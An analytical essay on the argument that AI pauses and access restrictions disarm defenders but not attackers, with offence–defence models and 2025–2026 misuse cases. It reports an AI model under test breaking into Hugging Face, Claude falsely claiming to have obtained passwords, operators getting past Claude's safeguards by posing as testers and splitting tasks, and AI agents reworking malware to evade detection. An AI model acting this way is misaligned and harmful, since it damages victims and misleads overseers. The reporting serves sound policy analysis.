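# The argument that AI pauses and restrictions disarm defenders but not criminals or adversaries

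## What does the argument say, and which restrictions is it about?

Opponents of limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that the limits disarm defenders, because law-abiding companies stop building or using the best systems while criminals and hostile governments carry on. Security executives made this argument in 2023 against a proposed six-month halt to training new AI models. By 2026 chip makers, investors and free-market think tanks were making it against a much wider set of measures, in words that recall older slogans about guns and encryption. Most of the debate concerns computer security, though people on both sides extend it to biological weapons and rivalry with China.

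An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and few companies can train them. How far a model can be restricted depends largely on where its weights are kept. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a service, so it can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, works this way, and OpenAI and Google mostly do too. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that companies signed in support of such models, concedes that a developer loses control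 of the weights on release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

Much of what a frontier model can do in computer security is dual use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. When a model reads a program and finds a vulnerability (a flaw that someone could abuse), it has done the first part of both a repair and an attack. The software's maintainer can then write a fix, while an attacker can write an exploit, a working method of abusing the flaw. In an August 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the consultant Brian Williamson cited the security expert Anne Neuberger for the point that attacking and defending a network begin with identical steps. Restricting those steps hinders both attackers and defenders, and the dispute is over which side it hinders more.

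### Four kinds of restriction

People who argue about "restricting AI" may have any of four measures in mind, and the measures take different things from different people.

A development pause temporarily halts the training of more capable models. The best-known proposal is Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that systems already on the market would stay in use and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". A hospital's security team, for example, would have kept its existing tools but waited longer for a better model.

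An access restriction limits who may use an existing model. Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. R Street, a free-market think tank, recounted in June that Anthropic offered it to 50 organisations in April 2026, under a scheme named Project Glasswing, and later to 200. A bank that was not on the list could not use the model, and neither could criminals unless they found some way in.

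Safeguards are refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer builds into a model or service, and they apply to everyone who uses it. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Williamson in CEPA, Hugging Face had access to commercial frontier models, but their safeguards stopped it from using them to investigate, so it did the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines.

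A use ban forbids a group or country from using a tool that others still have. According to press reports, some US officials were considering one in July 2026 that would have required American companies to stop using Chinese open-weight models. The weights would have stayed on the internet for everyone else. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected that the ban would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

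The claim that restrictions bind only people who obey them fits a use ban almost perfectly, but it fits the other measures less well. A developer enforces an access restriction on a closed model at its own servers, which block criminals and small charities alike if they lack an approved account, whether or not they are willing to obey. A criminal then has to deceive the developer, steal an account or find another model. A pause applies to the few laboratories able to train a frontier model. Ransomware gangs are not among them, so what matters is whether they eventually get a better model from a laboratory that ignores the pause, perhaps in another country.

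### The argument in four steps

Without the slogans, the argument has this form:

1. Restrictions bind those who obey them.
2. Attackers do not obey, or they can switch to another model or method (substitution).
3. Defenders need the capability that the restriction takes away.
4. So the restriction shifts the balance towards attackers.

An "attacker" is anyone who uses AI to cause harm unlawfully or on behalf of a hostile state, and a "defender" is anyone who protects systems or people from harm, such as a bank's security staff or a public health agency. The balance in step 4 is the offence–defence balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them.

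Each premise can be checked against evidence. For premise 1, on obedience, the questions below are whether rival states and companies would keep going if one of them paused, and what effect earlier bans on dual-use tools had. Premise 2, on substitution, depends on whether criminals and state hackers use the same AI models as everyone else, and on how soon people shut out of the best models find a substitute. For premise 3, on what defenders need, the questions are what happened when the US government cut off two leading models in June 2026, and whether AI in defenders' hands makes people safer. It also matters whether safeguards lock out defenders, and whether vetted access, which reserves stronger models for approved users, solves that problem.

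The conclusion does not follow from the three premises as they stand, so it needs to be tested separately. A substitute may be worse than the original or take longer to get, and defenders can use substitutes too, as Hugging Face did. Williamson, who opposes restrictions, concedes in CEPA that they may delay determined hackers. The first question is therefore under what conditions a restriction would hurt defenders more than attackers.

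### 2023: the six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, and by early May it had 27,565 signatures. The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and covered "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI.

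Security executives objected within days. Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, told the technology news site VentureBeat that pausing the next generation of AI "will not stop unscrupulous actors" from taking it in dangerous directions. He added that AI is applied mathematics and that no legislature can prevent people from doing mathematics. Jeff Pollard, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that pretending a pause would help would only hurt security teams in the long run. Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace objected more narrowly that a short halt to training would not settle who is liable when someone misuses AI.

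*Halt and Catch Fire* (Yiga, 2023) quotes more such reactions. Roger Thornton, a partner at the investment firm Ballistic Ventures, said that "merciless competitors and nefarious actors are not going to slow down". Andrew Robinson, chief security officer at the software company 6clicks, thought that defenders would be unready for a wave of AI-written phishing emails and malware "if defenders pause for six months". Robinson's fear would make sense if anyone had proposed a ban on using AI for defence, but the letter did not ask defenders to pause. A security company could have kept building phishing detectors on GPT-4 throughout.

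Davi Ottenheimer, an executive at the data company Inrupt, took the opposite view in Yiga's article. Ottenheimer defended Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, although anyone with a virtual private network (VPN) could get round it. Ottenheimer argued that having to use a VPN was useful in itself, because people who did so would probably be more careful. This argument was about the privacy of ordinary users. It does not directly apply to criminals, who have stronger reasons to get round a ban, but it does show that a restriction can achieve something even if people can evade it.

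The bluntest version of the argument appeared in *The AI Genie Is Out Of The Bottle*, published by Arctic Wolf, which sells security services. The article says that legislators have fought the drug trade for decades and dealers ignore them, that hackers and hostile states would ignore an American moratorium on AI in the same way, and that a pause "would only sideline the good guys". It does not call for leaving AI unregulated. It says the effectiveness of attackers' AI tools "doesn't matter" so long as attackers are known to be developing them. But the conclusion depends most on how effective those tools are, and this matters a great deal for step 4. If the criminals' home-made models are poor, defenders lose little of their lead in a six-month halt at the frontier.

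R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*, by Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute, Adam Thierer of R Street and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, makes the geopolitical version of the argument. It recalls that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its programme, and concludes that "good actors with AI will be necessary to block bad AI actors". It wrongly describes the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research", and it objects on strategic grounds to a "unilateral halt", although the signatories had asked for a halt that included all the key actors. Its doubt about whether China would join such a halt was still reasonable. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months is too short for others to catch up.

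That reply is less convincing than it used to be. In July 2026, the security researcher Joshua Saxe estimated that open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones. If he is right, a six-month pause in frontier development could give open-weight models, which nobody can monitor, enough time to catch up, provided their developers kept working.

Supporters and opponents of a pause still misunderstand each other about what it would stop. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imagined dialogue, a supporter explains that America and China would both slow the training of new systems while existing chatbots kept running. The opponent complains of not being heard and describes a unilateral pause in which China races ahead.

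### 2026: from pausing models to sharing them out

By 2026, Anthropic was choosing which organisations could use Mythos, and the US government had begun to intervene in who could use leading models. R Street, which had opposed the pause in 2023, now wrote that the debate should concern not whether such models exist but "who gets to them first". It argued that defenders have an advantage over attackers using the same model. A bank can run the model directly on its own source code and permanently remove flaws that an attacker can only exploit. A short list of approved users denies this advantage to defenders left off it, who are mostly smaller organisations. This objection fits premise 3 better than anything written against the 2023 letter, because the tool these organisations lack already exists and other defenders have it.

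David Sacks, an AI investor and adviser to President Trump, objected on different grounds. When the White House asked OpenAI to stage the release of its GPT-5.6 model in June, Sacks wrote that America departed from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind coding tests. Sacks warned that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He hardly mentioned criminals, and worried instead that America would lose its lead to a rival state.

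Saxe (2026) gives the most closely reasoned version of the argument by a security practitioner, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Saxe argues that attackers already have powerful tools, since they can take an open-weight model, strip out its safety training and train it further for attack. They have good reason to avoid closed models, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing hardware and can check their software before releasing it. Defenders also have more to gain from AI, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation by traditional means. Saxe recommends making frontier security capabilities widely available through closed models, "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response".

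Monitoring of that kind is itself a safeguard, so Saxe objects to exclusion but not to oversight. Saxe also observes that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for several years without transforming crime, and that it has so far mostly improved existing tactics. If so, wide release looks less dangerous, but defenders who wait a few months for a new model also have less to fear in the meantime.

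Saxe also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, and admits that this could give attackers more capability that others can't see. But Saxe thinks a world whose servers run on Chinese-controlled models would be more dangerous. Saxe does not quantify either risk.

On 24 July, with the ban on Chinese models in the news, Nvidia and 24 other companies and groups published their letter on open weights. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Most of the letter is about cost, competition and customers' control over their own data. In a paragraph or two on security, the signatories argue that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" where attackers use advanced AI, and that open weights let many teams find and fix flaws. Amodei, writing for Anthropic three days later, agreed with much of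 the letter but not with the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Amodei presented this as a concern to be settled by testing, not as a finding. It marks a limit of the security argument, which is based almost wholly on software, where a maintainer can sometimes ship a fix in a day.

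The next open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", revived the subject of slowing down. In it, published on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later and stressed that the signers were asking for preparation, not a change of speed now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and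 Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

Many critics answered as though they did. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collected the responses. Thierer, who had co-written the 2023 attack on the pause, argued that a global pacing body would not constrain China and would leave America more vulnerable. Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. The signers shared that fear, which is why they had asked for an international mechanism. Still, such a mechanism is meant to be used, so it is fair to ask before building it whether China would ever take part.

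Proposals for an outright pause had returned by August, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in a letter to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) replied that a pause would "take the technological lead out of defenders' hands". This improves on most of the 2023 versions of the argument because it explains how a pause would hurt defenders. Londoño argues that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, while defenders stay ahead only by having a better one, so a pause would let attackers catch up.

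### Who profits from which answer

Nearly everyone in this debate has money at stake. McAfee, Darktrace and Arctic Wolf sell protection against the criminals they warn about. Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, recently co-founded Abundant Security, according to ChinaTalk. Sacks invests in AI, and Williamson's consultancy has had technology companies as clients. None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Nvidia has another reason to favor open models, because many of the buyers who can run them, unlike the largest cloud companies, have not designed chips they could use instead of Nvidia's. Delay also costs closed laboratories money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that a laboratory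 recoups much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

The laboratories that call for limits have commercial interests too. Anthropic sells closed models, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public that summer, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). It would benefit from rules that burden open-weight rivals. About half of the early signers of "Pacing the Frontier" worked at Anthropic, and critics spoke of regulatory capture, meaning that established companies were using safety rules to keep out newcomers. O'Callahan, one of the signers, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew on the list was sincere.

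He may well be right, but that would not show that the signers are correct about AI. A security company gains when customers fear criminals armed with AI, but this motive does not show that the company is wrong. How fast attackers switch from one model to another does not depend on who reports it. Some researchers with no product to sell also reach similar conclusions. In CSET's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University call blocking access an unsustainable answer to AI-enabled attacks, which is a milder claim than that it disarms defenders.

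A speaker's interest is more useful as a guide to which claims need outside evidence. A vendor's forecast of a crime wave needs a lot of it, while an admission that runs against the speaker's own business needs less. Both camps have made such admissions. Amodei said that a ban on Chinese models would not stop attackers, and acknowledged that it would shield American AI companies from competition. Nvidia and its co-signers, who want more open-weight models in the world, signed a statement that a developer cannot control them after release.

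## Under what conditions would a restriction hurt defenders more than attackers?

A restriction on AI can hinder attackers who are willing to break it, because it often applies to somebody else, such as a developer. Suppose a town forbids locksmiths to sell master keys. If the locksmiths comply, a burglar who ignores the rule still has no master key unless he already owns one, tricks a locksmith, or buys one in the next town. Similarly, an attacker shut out of a closed model needs a way around the developer's controls. One may be easy to find, but the attacker's willingness to break rules does not make it easy.

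A rule on a supplier can cut off all of its users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access even though they had not agreed to the restriction, and so did any criminals who had accounts.

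Which side a restriction hurts more depends on how much it reduces what each could otherwise do. Defenders can obey a rule without being harmed by it. For example, a hospital loses nothing by complying with a ban on a model it never meant to use.

### Four quantities that decide the outcome

An access restriction or a pause depends mostly on developers complying, and a handful of large companies is easier to supervise than a criminal underworld. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that supervision gets harder as more companies learn to build capable models. Lohn (2025) writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that even a compliant developer may have too many customers to screen, and that the ones it rejects may find a less scrupulous provider. But Lohn thinks rival countries might agree to refuse service to terrorists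 and some criminals. A restriction could therefore stop a terrorist group without stopping an intelligence service.

Dependence is how much worse each side does without the restricted model. A thief who logs in with a stolen password hardly needs a frontier model, while a volunteer maintaining a lot of unreviewed code might benefit greatly from one. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. This suggests that many attackers could manage with a weaker model, and that defenders could stop many of those attacks without a frontier model, by installing updates and changing passwords.

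Substitution time is how long someone denied access must wait for an equally good alternative. For a closed model, this is usually at most the open-weight lag, the time it takes open-weight models to catch up (measured in a later section). Once an open-weight model catches up, both attackers and defenders can download it, unless another rule stops the defenders.

The last quantity is how quickly each side can put an available model to use. Attackers are probably faster. Lohn notes that they tend to work in small, autonomous groups, while defenders need approval to buy a tool and sometimes to wipe an infected computer. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that slow adoption by defenders will give attackers an opening in the short term, but that AI will favour defence in the long term.

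### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A developer finishes a new closed model at month 0, and open-weight models reach the same level at month 6. Defenders need 3 months after a model's release to start using it, and attackers need 1. Each side uses whichever version it can get first, and takes as long to adopt an open-weight model as a closed one.

| Policy | Attackers start using the capability | Defenders start using the capability | Lead |
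|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 + 1 = month 1 | 0 + 3 = month 3 | Attackers by 3 − 1 = 2 months |
| Nobody gets the closed model for 3 months | 3 + 1 = month 4 | 3 + 3 = month 6 | Attackers by 6 − 4 = 2 months |
| Nobody gets the closed model for 9 months | 6 + 1 = month 7, with an open-weight model | 6 + 3 = month 9, with an open-weight model | Attackers by 9 − 7 = 2 months |
| As above, and defenders may not use open-weight models | 6 + 1 = month 7 | 9 + 3 = month 12 | Attackers by 12 − 7 = 5 months |
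| Vetted defenders get the closed model at once, everyone else after 3 months | 3 + 1 = month 4 | 0 + 3 = month 3 | Defenders by 4 − 3 = 1 month |
| Vetted defenders get the closed model at once, everyone else after 9 months | 6 + 1 = month 7, with an open-weight model | 0 + 3 = month 3 | Defenders by 7 − 3 = 4 months |

Withholding the model from everyone delays attackers and defenders equally, so attackers keep the 2-month lead they would have had anyway. A longer delay doesn't change this, because both sides turn to open-weight models after month 6.

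A little algebra shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Let *R* be the length of the restriction, *L* the open-weight lag, *d* the defenders' adoption time and *a* the attackers'. Anyone who has to wait gets the capability at the earlier of *R* and *L*, written min(*R*, *L*). The attackers' lead is then

(min(*R*, *L*) + *d*) − (min(*R*, *L*) + *a*) = *d* − *a*,

and the length of the restriction has dropped out. Forbidding defenders to use open-weight models adds *R* − *L* to the attackers' lead whenever the restriction outlasts the lag, which here means 9 − 6 = 3 extra months. With a 3-month restriction, the same ban would have added nothing.

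Under vetted access, the defenders' lead is min(*R*, *L*) − (*d* − *a*). In the example, vetted defenders get ahead only if other users have to wait more than 2 months. The open-weight lag limits that lead, so making other users wait beyond month 6 gains the defenders nothing more.

The slogan about disarming defenders fits the fourth row of the table, where the rules stop defenders from using a substitute that attackers still have. A ban on using open-weight models would have this effect. If such a ban had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in.

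The slogan also holds in a case that the table omits. Suppose criminals use stolen accounts to get into the closed model on the first day, while the developer withholds it from everyone else. If the criminals start using it at month 1, a 3-month restriction gives them a 5-month lead, because defenders start at month 6. A 9-month restriction gives them an 8-month lead. But the criminals would have to get past the developer's controls repeatedly, which takes more than a willingness to break rules.

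### What the example leaves out

The calculations treat a capability as either present or absent. In practice, open-weight models might be good enough to write deceptive emails months before they can find difficult flaws in an operating system. A restriction on the better model would then barely affect an attacker who only wants the emails.

The example also treats all defenders alike. Under the 9-month scheme with vetted access, a small company that is not on the list starts using an open-weight model at month 9, 2 months after attackers. Relative to attackers, it is no worse off than it would be with no restriction, but it does not benefit directly from vetted access. It may benefit indirectly, since a software maker that finds a flaw can send the fix to all its customers.

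The attackers' lead in months doesn't measure harm either. If nobody gets the model for 9 months, attackers start at month 7 instead of month 1, and defenders can use those 6 months for work that needs no new model, such as replacing old software. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends making the most of such "adaptation buffers", which *Helen Toner*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, defines as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its becoming widely accessible. A blanket delay lengthens this buffer without changing the attackers' lead.

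The value of the longer buffer depends on whether anyone uses it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) doubt that companies with few security staff and a lot of old software will, since they tend to spend on security only after an attack. Still, a company that won't adopt the new model for years loses almost nothing directly when a developer withholds it, and it benefits from every month the restriction delays attackers.

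### What happens when both sides get better tools

A 2-month lead might be harmless or disastrous, depending on what each side can do with the model. Scholars of war have long studied a related question, which they call the offence–defence balance. Many analysts think attackers have the advantage in computer security, although Lohn reports that there is no consensus. The effect of a restriction depends less on who has the advantage now than on which way the balance moves when both sides gain or lose the same tool.

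*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. It compares defence to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because the enemy can march round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. Greater investment by both sides therefore tends to help the attacker at first, while there are gaps to exploit, and later the defender, as the gaps begin to close.

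Their model of software security concerns zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a system contains *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. If neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to have this many zero-days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The defender misses a fraction (*N* − *D*) / *N* of the vulnerabilities. In the model, the defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the vulnerabilities that it found and the defender missed.

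If a system has 100 vulnerabilities and each side finds 20, the attacker has 20 × 80 / 100 = 16 zero-days. If a new model lets each side find 40, the attacker has 40 × 60 / 100 = 24, so releasing the model to everyone makes the system less safe. But if each side can already find 60 and the new model raises that to 90, the attacker's zero-days fall from 24 to 9. When both sides find the same number, the attacker's zero-days peak at 25, when each side finds half the vulnerabilities.

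A restriction that treats both sides alike can thus hurt defenders more than attackers, even if nobody evades it. This happens when the new model would have taken defenders far enough past the halfway point, but before that point the restriction protects them.

The formula also shows how much more it matters when only one side gets the model. Suppose both sides again start at 20 and only defenders improve to 40, as under vetted access. Attackers then have 20 × 60 / 100 = 12 zero-days, down from 16 before anyone had the new model. If only attackers improve to 40, as when a ban binds only defenders, they have 40 × 80 / 100 = 32.

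Nobody knows how far along this curve real software is. Before its June withdrawal, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. That suggests defenders had been missing a lot, even in software many experts had examined. It doesn't show whether the model would take defenders past the halfway point or only make vulnerabilities easier for both sides to find.

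Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that the model is simplified. It assumes that nobody introduces new vulnerabilities during the contest, although programmers constantly do, and AI now helps them write more code. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar automated tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender, who can fix them. Weighing these factors, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous, but expect it to benefit defenders in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

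The value of vetted access also depends on how many of the same vulnerabilities the defenders' and attackers' AIs find. Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that finds a million possible ways in and a weak attacking AI that finds a thousand. If the strong model finds everything the weak one does, the attacker is left with no way in. But if both search at random, the defender may miss some of the attacker's thousand, and the attacker may need only one. A restriction that pushes attackers towards a weaker but quite different model might therefore protect defenders less than the gap in ability suggests.

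Finding a flaw is also only part of closing it. Lohn points out that writing a fix has historically taken much less time than getting everyone to install it. In a government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In the formula, *D* should therefore count only the flaws that defenders have removed. Restricting a model that finds flaws hurts defenders little if they already have more fixes than they can install. It hurts them more if the model would also have helped them test and install the fixes.

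*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first, in finding flaws, responding faster to break-ins, or both, and an attacker who then decides whether an attack is worth its cost. When attacking is extremely cheap, the defender does best to put all its extra money into response. When attacking costs somewhat more, it does best to invest in both. Investing just enough in both to deter the attacker costs 2.58 units, compared with 3.40 for finding flaws alone. These results come from a mathematical model rather than observed attacks, but they suggest that losing a flaw-finding tool hurts defenders least when attacks are cheapest.

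Defenders have comparatively good prospects in software because a program contains a finite number of flaws. For missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe found no point at which the advantage shifts to the defender, since each interceptor can miss and the defender probably cannot launch enough of them. If both sides keep adding missiles in the same proportion, more get through. Biology may be similar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. In such a field, withholding a model from everyone could help defenders even if they would have adopted it first.

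### Who can turn a model into security

The formula counts flaws found, not money spent or models bought. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that how well an organisation turns such resources into results depends heavily on how well it manages complicated technology. She defines the balance by comparing benefits minus costs for the attacker and the defender. In her view, much of attackers' apparent advantage comes from their simpler goals and from poor management by defenders.

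*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a researcher's summary of her own work for International Security, uses Stuxnet as its main case. According to the summary, this American and Israeli computer attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The largest expense was intelligence about how the plant worked, much of which existed only in engineers' heads. An attacker planning something similar would still need that intelligence, whatever AI model was available, and a better model would not fix a defender's poor management.

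Slayton concludes that the offense-defense balance is meaningful only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. This makes it hard to argue that restrictions disarm defenders in general. The same restriction might barely affect a sabotage operation like Stuxnet, stop an amateur who cannot write an exploit, and delay a software company's security fixes.

Lohn examined how AI would change nine advantages that scholars have claimed for attackers and nine claimed for defenders, and found no single answer. One of his points is that expertise from AI helps most where human experts are scarce. Large technology companies already have skilled teams, but a small water utility may have none, so a restriction on expert-level models could hurt the utility more. The same applies to attackers, since a terrorist group without skilled hackers has more to gain from these models than an intelligence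 service with hundreds.

Inside a defender's own network, a restriction on the largest models takes away something the defender is better able to use than an intruder. The defender can run a large model on powerful machines and let it read everything. An intruder has to use a small model on the victim's computers or send data out to a larger one, and either may give the intruder away. Lohn's example is a gigabyte of software, which the defender can scan easily and the intruder cannot. Such a restriction does not favour attackers in the same way when they search publicly available code for flaws, because they can do that on their own machines without alerting anyone.

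### What a development pause takes from defenders

A development pause leaves existing models in use, so a bank and a criminal can both keep scanning the bank's code with the models they have. The bank misses flaws that the next model would have found, along with any help that model would have given in testing and installing fixes faster.

A pause does offer slow adopters some compensation, because it gives them time to catch up. Lohn argues that rapid progress benefits attackers more when bureaucracy holds defenders back. Suppose developers release a better model to everyone every 2 months and, as in the worked example, attackers take 1 month to adopt each model and defenders take 3. Attackers are then always one model ahead. If development stops, defenders catch up 3 months after the last release, and both sides use the same model until the pause ends.

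A pause hurts defenders more if developers have been giving each new model to vetted defenders first. Londoño's objection that a pause takes the technological lead away from defenders applies only if they have a lead, and early access gives them one. In the example, attackers match the last model at month 7 by adopting an open-weight equivalent. Defenders might have moved on to a better model by then, but the pause prevents that, so they lose their lead.

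That calculation assumes that open-weight developers keep working during the pause. If they only catch up, attackers and defenders end up even. If they build something better, attackers will probably adopt it 2 months before defenders do, as with any other new model. Defenders fall further behind only if something keeps them from using it, such as a ban on foreign models or a company policy.

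## Do criminals and state hackers use the same AI models as everyone else?

Many of them do. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all found state hackers and criminals using their ordinary commercial services. A restriction could reach these attackers, because a developer could close their accounts. It is harder to say what share of attackers use closed models, or how much losing access would hinder them, because most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the services.

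### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes the link slightly more cautiously as a "likely China nexus". The group targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

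Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and prepare a way in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving permission. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace and pattern of requests. The percentage measures effort, not how much the campaign depended on Claude. A state with plenty of hackers might have attacked the same organisations anyway, but more slowly or a few at a time.

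The operators got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security company employees who were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and the authorities.

Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Their other tools were mostly free programs that professional security testers use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts found these tools unsophisticated and thought the attacks were novel for their orchestration and volume. If so, the group could have used another model instead of Claude, provided it could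 also work for hours with little supervision.

### Cases since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, criminals and lone individuals were also running largely automated attacks, some with attack software that anyone can download. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) adds a criminal case in which Google does not believe the attackers used its own model, Gemini. Neither company gives percentages for the AI's share of the work in these cases, so the table describes it in words.

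| Attacker | Model | What the AI did | Targets and results | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Claude | Helped at every stage, from choosing targets to extracting stolen data | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe; mail stolen from at least eight | Anthropic disrupted it |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Claude | Searched security products for flaws around the clock and wrote exploits | About 50 organisations; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month | Anthropic banned the accounts |
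| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Claude, partly through stolen access | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Among others, a software company and about 200 of its customers | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Claude and other providers' models | Searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them | About 30 AI companies in four days | Anthropic disrupted it |
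| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Claude, through stolen access | Helped write exploits and searched for ways in | 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics; access to at least 14 | Anthropic disrupted it |
| Criminals whom Google does not name | Unknown | Helped find a zero-day and write the exploit | A mass attack on users of a popular administration tool, still at the planning stage | Google alerted the tool's maker, possibly in time |

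In the Russian case, a well-equipped group used a commercial model to help its malware escape detection. When a security product flagged the malware, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the product stopped flagging it. Publishing a new detection used to slow attackers down. Anthropic thinks that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, evade detections faster than defenders produce them.

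OpenAI has reported more modest cases. *Russian-speaking malware tooling* (2025) describes an operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware and programs that steal passwords. *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts used for phishing and writing scripts. The accounts overlapped with known hacking groups and appeared to serve Chinese intelligence needs. OpenAI's newest threat report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers Russian and Iranian propaganda, not hacking.

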